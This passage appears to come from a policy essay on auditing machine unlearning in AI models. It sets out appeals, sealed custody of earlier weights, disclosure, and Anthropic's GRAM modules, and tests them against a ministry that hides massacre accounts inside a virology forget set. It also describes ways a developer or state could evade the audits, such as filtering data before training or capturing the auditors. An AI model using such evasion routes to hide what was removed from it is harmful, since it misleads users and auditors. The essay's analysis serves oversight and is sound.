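Appeals can catch errors that sampling misses, because outsiders may know which document to look for. A survivors' association could give the custodians its copy of the commission's report and ask whether the forget set includes it. An attacker might use appeals to find out whether a developer considers a protocol dangerous, so the custodians should answer only about documents that fail the harm test. If the commission's report is in the set, the developer should remove it, repeat the unlearning from the earlier weights and release a corrected model.

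A fixed review date helps people who don't know they have something to appeal. After two years, for example, a method might have become so widely available that removing it from the model no longer protects anyone. A dishonest developer could renew every removal automatically, so approval should expire unless the panel renews it and gives reasons. Neither an appeal nor a review can correct copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

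### The two requests

The table applies the eight criteria to the health agency's request and the ministry's request. The last column covers the case where the ministry has arranged for 50 accounts of the massacre to be included in the agency's forget set of 20,000 documents.

| Criterion | Health agency | Ministry asks openly | Ministry hides the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and reason | Names the methods to remove and the virology to keep | Cites "public order" and sets no clear limit | Uses the agency's wording and passes |
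| Harm test | Protocols pass, outbreak histories come out | Accounts fail | Papers pass, any account a reviewer reads fails |
| Separate approval | Panel approves the narrower set | Panel refuses | Panel approves if it sees only the papers |
| Commitment | Fixes the set | Could be perfectly valid | Fixes the accounts in the set as evidence |
| Custody | Allows a rerun | Preserves the accounts | Preserves the accounts |
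| Disclosure | Names the type of method | Has to name the massacre or mislead | Names only virology |
| Tests before and after | Some virology lost, history unchanged | Massacre lost | Massacre lost, perhaps in only one language |
| Sample of 59, appeals, review | Sample probably clean | Almost every document out of scope | 14% chance of finding an account, much higher with a full search |

The open request fails as soon as anyone asks what harm the accounts could help someone do. The hidden request passes the check of the written scope and perhaps the approval step, so finding it requires a full search of the forget set or a test of the model. The developer can't easily evade both. If it leaves the accounts out of the committed set and unlearns them separately, the search finds nothing, but a test still shows that the model has lost its knowledge of the massacre, and rerunning the unlearning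 on the committed set no longer reproduces the released weights.

The health agency's request also has a problem, because the experiments with WMDP suggest that the model will lose some ordinary virology. The panel would have to decide how much loss is acceptable, and might ask the developer to try a narrower forget set or another method. If the tests also showed damage to the model's knowledge of past outbreaks, reviewers would look for those events in the forget set. If they found none, the damage was probably accidental, though the developer should still repair it.

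A ministry that wanted to evade these criteria would ask the developer to filter the massacre out of the data before training. Auditors would then have no forget set to sample and no earlier weights that contained the event. The criteria can cover filtering only if developers also keep a record of what they reject. For a web-scale dataset, a developer might store the filter, hashes of all rejected documents and a large random sample of their text. Historians could then check whether the filter had rejected a particular report. These records would not cover reports that the developer never collected.

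### Objections to disclosure and custody

For familiar hazards, a list of removed topics gives attackers little help, though safety teams may object that it shows them where to look. The WMDP questions are public, and OpenAI and Moonshot have already announced which kinds of knowledge they reduced. Secrecy also may not work well, since researchers can often detect unlearning by comparing versions of a model. Marino and colleagues also point out that forgetting something too thoroughly can reveal that it was in the training data.

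The objection is much stronger for a hazard that few people know about. If a developer announced that it had removed a newly discovered way to defeat a vaccine, the announcement could prompt people to search for the method. The developer could instead give the panel a full description, tell the public only that it had removed one confidential topic in biology, and publish the topic on a fixed later date unless the panel extends the delay. A ministry would be tempted to use the same exception, so the panel should allow it only for content that passes the harm test, and should publish how many topics are currently withheld.

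Another objection is that sealed custody keeps the hazard in existence. The earlier weights are usually more dangerous than the forget set, which is mostly papers already in libraries, because someone without training could use the weights to explain and combine those papers. If thieves had a 1% chance of stealing the weights each year, the chance over ten years would be about 10%. A developer that has deleted every other copy for safety would have reason to object to that risk.

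Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio on GRAM, a method of building models that puts each category of dual-use knowledge in a removable module. When the model trains on virology text, for example, only the virology module learns from it. Deleting the module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. Custodians could store the module separately from the rest of the model, so that thieves would need to steal both. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

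GRAM could also make censorship more convenient. With four modules, each of which can be on or off, a single training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations. A developer that made a module for a country's recent history could sell that country's government a version without the module and keep the full version for everyone else. The criteria would have to apply each time a developer created or switched off a module.

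For ordinary models, it seems reasonable to keep the earlier weights at least until the first review and any appeals are over. If the panel then decides the weights are too dangerous to keep, it can approve their destruction and record its reasons, as an archive would under a disposal authority. The forget set and all the test results should stay in custody longer. Without the earlier weights, auditors could no longer rerun the unlearning, but they could still see what the developer had chosen to remove.

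### When the state controls the auditor

The hardest objection is that a government seeking to erase a massacre can also appoint the panel, the custodians and the testers. These appointees would approve the scope, classify accounts of the massacre as dangerous and certify the result. The criteria might then do harm, because an official certificate could persuade foreign users that the model was sound. China already gives its inspectors a right to information about training data, but this does not help historians outside the government.

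No procedure that operates entirely inside such a state can solve this, so the best protection is to put parts of the system out of the state's reach. The developer could publish its commitments abroad, and custodians in several countries could each hold part of the key. Foreign researchers can test downloadable weights without permission from the state or the developer. In the Qwen experiments, people outside China showed that the models still contained facts that their answers usually denied.

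A state can respond by forbidding its companies to take part in foreign audits. Outsiders could then learn only a little from a company's refusal, since companies may also refuse because of cost, trade secrets or fear of theft. Buyers could still insist on the criteria. For example, a school system or library that wanted a model for history lessons could require a foreign audit in its contract and choose another model if the developer declined.

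The sealed evidence may also help later investigators. In South Africa, investigators recovered a good deal from backup tapes and lists that the security police had failed to destroy. If custodians abroad hold the forget set and the approvals, a future court could read the names of the officials who asked for the massacre to be removed. That won't help a student who asks the model about it today, and it may not deter a government that expects to stay in power. A government could also avoid the deposit by filtering out the material instead of unlearning it, and keeping no record of what the filter rejected.
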